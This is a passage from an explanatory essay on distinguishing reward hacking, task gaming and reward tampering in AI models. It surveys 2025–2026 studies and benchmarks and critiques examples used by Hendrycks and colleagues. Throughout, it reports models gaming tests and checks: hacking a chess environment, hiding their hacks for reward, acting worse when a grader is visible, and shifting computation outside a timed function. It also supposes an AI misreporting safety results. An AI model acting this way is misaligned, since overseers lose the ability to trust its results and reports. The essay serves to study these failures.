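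Even if OpenAI had rewarded only honest solutions, the model might still have learned to keep trying until something passed, and applied that habit to a task it couldn't do. It would then have gamed METR's task without ever exploiting a training reward, and a developer who searched the training environments for loopholes would have found none to fix.

This explanation of o1-preview's behaviour is speculative, but task gaming can certainly arise without a faulty reward. According to the post, researchers have produced it by training on documents about reward hacking, and also in training where every outcome was labelled correctly. A model can also exploit a faulty reward without gaming a task. If a reward model slightly overrates the word "genuinely", a chatbot may learn to use it constantly, which isn't cheating on any task a user has set. A more serious case is the training run in Google's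 October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, in which a model learned to mention its hacks less often because hiding them earned reward, whatever the task.

Confusing the two can mislead readers. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites a test by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 hacked a chess environment in 88 per cent of runs. The forum post criticizes that research for introducing the subject with examples of faulty training rewards, when the experiment involved no training. A reader could easily mistake the 88 per cent for a finding about how OpenAI had rewarded o3.

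The two failures also carry different risks. A reward can teach a model something harmless, such as overusing a word, or something harmful, such as deception. Task gaming is mostly a nuisance for now, but it could matter a great deal if AI systems do safety research. For example, a system testing a new safety method might report that scores improved but, to present a clean success, omit that the model under test had also become more aware of being tested. The forum post suggests that such subtle cheating would be harder to get away with in capabilities research, where building a better model may be the easiest way to raise a benchmark score.

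People who prefer a single category can reply that the two failures often have the same cause. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, for example, the model cheated on coding tasks because training had rewarded it for cheating. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a comparison of two related models on tasks that require tools, in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited 0.6 per cent of the tasks and R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, exploited 13.9 per cent. *EvalSafetyGap* treats this result as suggestive because it covers one family of models and one set of tasks. The comparison also doesn't show that R1-Zero's rewards were faulty, since well-specified rewards might have taught it the same persistence.

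The distinction would nearly disappear for a reward seeker, a model that works out how training assigns its reward and wants that reward for its own sake. Training would then be one more task for it to game. The post reported no known example of such a model. The model in Anthropic's August 2026 experiment came somewhat closer, since it behaved worse when it could see a grader, but Anthropic had deliberately trained it in environments where it could cheat. Until reward seekers are common, it seems better to treat the two failures separately when looking for a cause. Some remedies for task gaming, such as Gomez's tool for reporting broken tests, can help whatever the cause.

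### Metrics that their owners chose

A second objection is that a wide category can lead people to blame an AI system for a measure its owner chose. Hendrycks and colleagues were fairly careful about this in 2021, and treated companies' distorted incentives and click-maximizing platforms separately from proxy gaming.

By 2023 that separation had disappeared, and Hendrycks and his two co-authors used recommender systems as their first AI example of proxy gaming. They wrote that time spent on YouTube or Facebook might seem to show that people value what they see, but that systems that maximize it often select enraging, exaggerated and addictive content. They did not mention the possibility that the companies wanted the attention itself, in which case time spent was a good measure of what they wanted.

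Their next example has a different weakness. Researchers reported in 2019 that software for identifying patients who needed extra care relied partly on past healthcare costs. The health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so the software gave the same risk rating to white patients and considerably sicker Black patients. It identified fewer than half as many Black patients for extra care as it should have.

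The health-care software case is good evidence that a poor proxy can do serious harm, but not evidence of gaming, because nobody searched for a loophole. Past costs already understated Black patients' needs before the software used them, so the designers needed a better measure of need. Predicting costs more accurately would not have removed the bias, and adversarial robustness would not have helped either.

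The objection is weaker against the category itself than against these uses of it. People who hear the cobra story usually blame the governor who offered the bounty, so calling something proxy gaming doesn't excuse whoever chose the proxy. The heading "rogue AIs" shifts more of the blame to the system, even though a feed that increases watch time is doing what engineers trained it to do, and the company can change it. Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted to warn about a far more powerful agent that pursues a flawed objective to an extreme. Recommender systems support the warning about flawed objectives but provide little evidence about whether people would lose control.

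### Tampering with the measure

The third objection is that describing these cases in terms of proxies obscures reward tampering. An agent can exploit a flaw in a measure without changing it, whereas an agent that tampers changes the measure itself or the score afterwards. The right defence against exploiting a flaw is to make the measure more accurate, while tampering calls for better security. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) makes a similar but broader distinction. Designers generally have to change what they reward if the reward is flawed, but they usually have to fix the environment if the agent has found a bug in it or escaped from it.

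The remedies do seem to differ in practice. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives agents realistic jobs in data engineering, forensics and performance work, and looks for exploits in their commands and in changes to protected files. *Every Model Cheats* reports that closing openings in the test environments reduced exploits by 87.7 per cent, without any change to the models. A more robust reward model could not have had this effect, because these agents were exploiting files and programs.

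However, *AI Finds A Way* also describes the boundary as fuzzy, because the reward and the environment together define the task. For example, Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview to speed up the training of a language model and measured the running time of one function. According to *Reward Hacking*, the model moved all the relevant computation into another function that ran outside the measured period, so the timed call did almost nothing. It didn't alter the clock. A designer could call this a flawed measure of speed or a badly constructed environment, and could fix it by timing the whole program or by preventing changes to the other function.

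Tampering is not a reason to prefer a narrower category either. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used a fairly broad category in 2016 and still listed environmental embedding as a separate source of reward hacking, with its own remedies. The 2021 passage left tampering out but could have covered it in a few more sentences. *RH-Detect* (2026), a collection of examples from eleven public datasets, shows that a broad classification can include tampering. It divides reward hacking into five main forms and lists changes to the reward code as a subcategory of environment exploitation, separate from flattering language and hardcoded answers.

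### What researchers mean by reward hacking in 2026

"Reward hacking" is still the more common term, but it now covers much of what "proxy gaming" was meant to cover in 2021. Developers use it on both sides of the forum post's distinction, for behaviour in tests and in training. In April 2026 Anthropic put its note on reward hacking in Claude Mythos Preview under task-based evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, has a section called "Reward hacking and lying in RL environments" as part of a review of training data.

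Research papers vary just as much in how they name and group these cases. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* sorts reward hacking into four levels, from long-winded and flattering answers up to manipulation of the environment. *AI Finds A Way* treats "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as synonyms. *Every Model Cheats* uses "specification gaming" rather than "reward hacking" for models that cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark.

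*Reward Hacking Benchmark* reverses the hierarchy of 2021 by making "proxy gaming / parser exploits" one of six kinds of reward hacking. This kind includes producing a file that passes a superficial format check but omits the content, and improving a running time that the agent itself reports. The scheme classifies only what models do, so it doesn't cover students or cobra breeders.

*HARVE* (2026) broadens the term in a different way. It studies reward models that prefer bad answers, including legal advice with invented cases or superfluous Latin maxims. It counts an answer as a hack if it omits a necessary caveat or consists of disclaimers. Some of the bad answers contain ordinary mistakes that were neither planted nor found by an optimizer. These answers reveal a weakness in the reward model, but a policy has hacked the reward only once it has learned to exploit that weakness.

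Because "reward hacking" has so many meanings, a reported rate is hard to interpret unless the researchers describe what they counted. *EvalSafetyGap* separates exploiting a learned reward, passing only the visible tests, manipulating the environment where code runs, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures, and it warns against pooling these into one rate. Pooling can mislead even within a single kind of test. Combining METR's results for o3 on research tasks and general software tasks gives a rate of 3.9 per cent, which is about five times the rate on the software tasks and an eighth of the rate on the research tasks.
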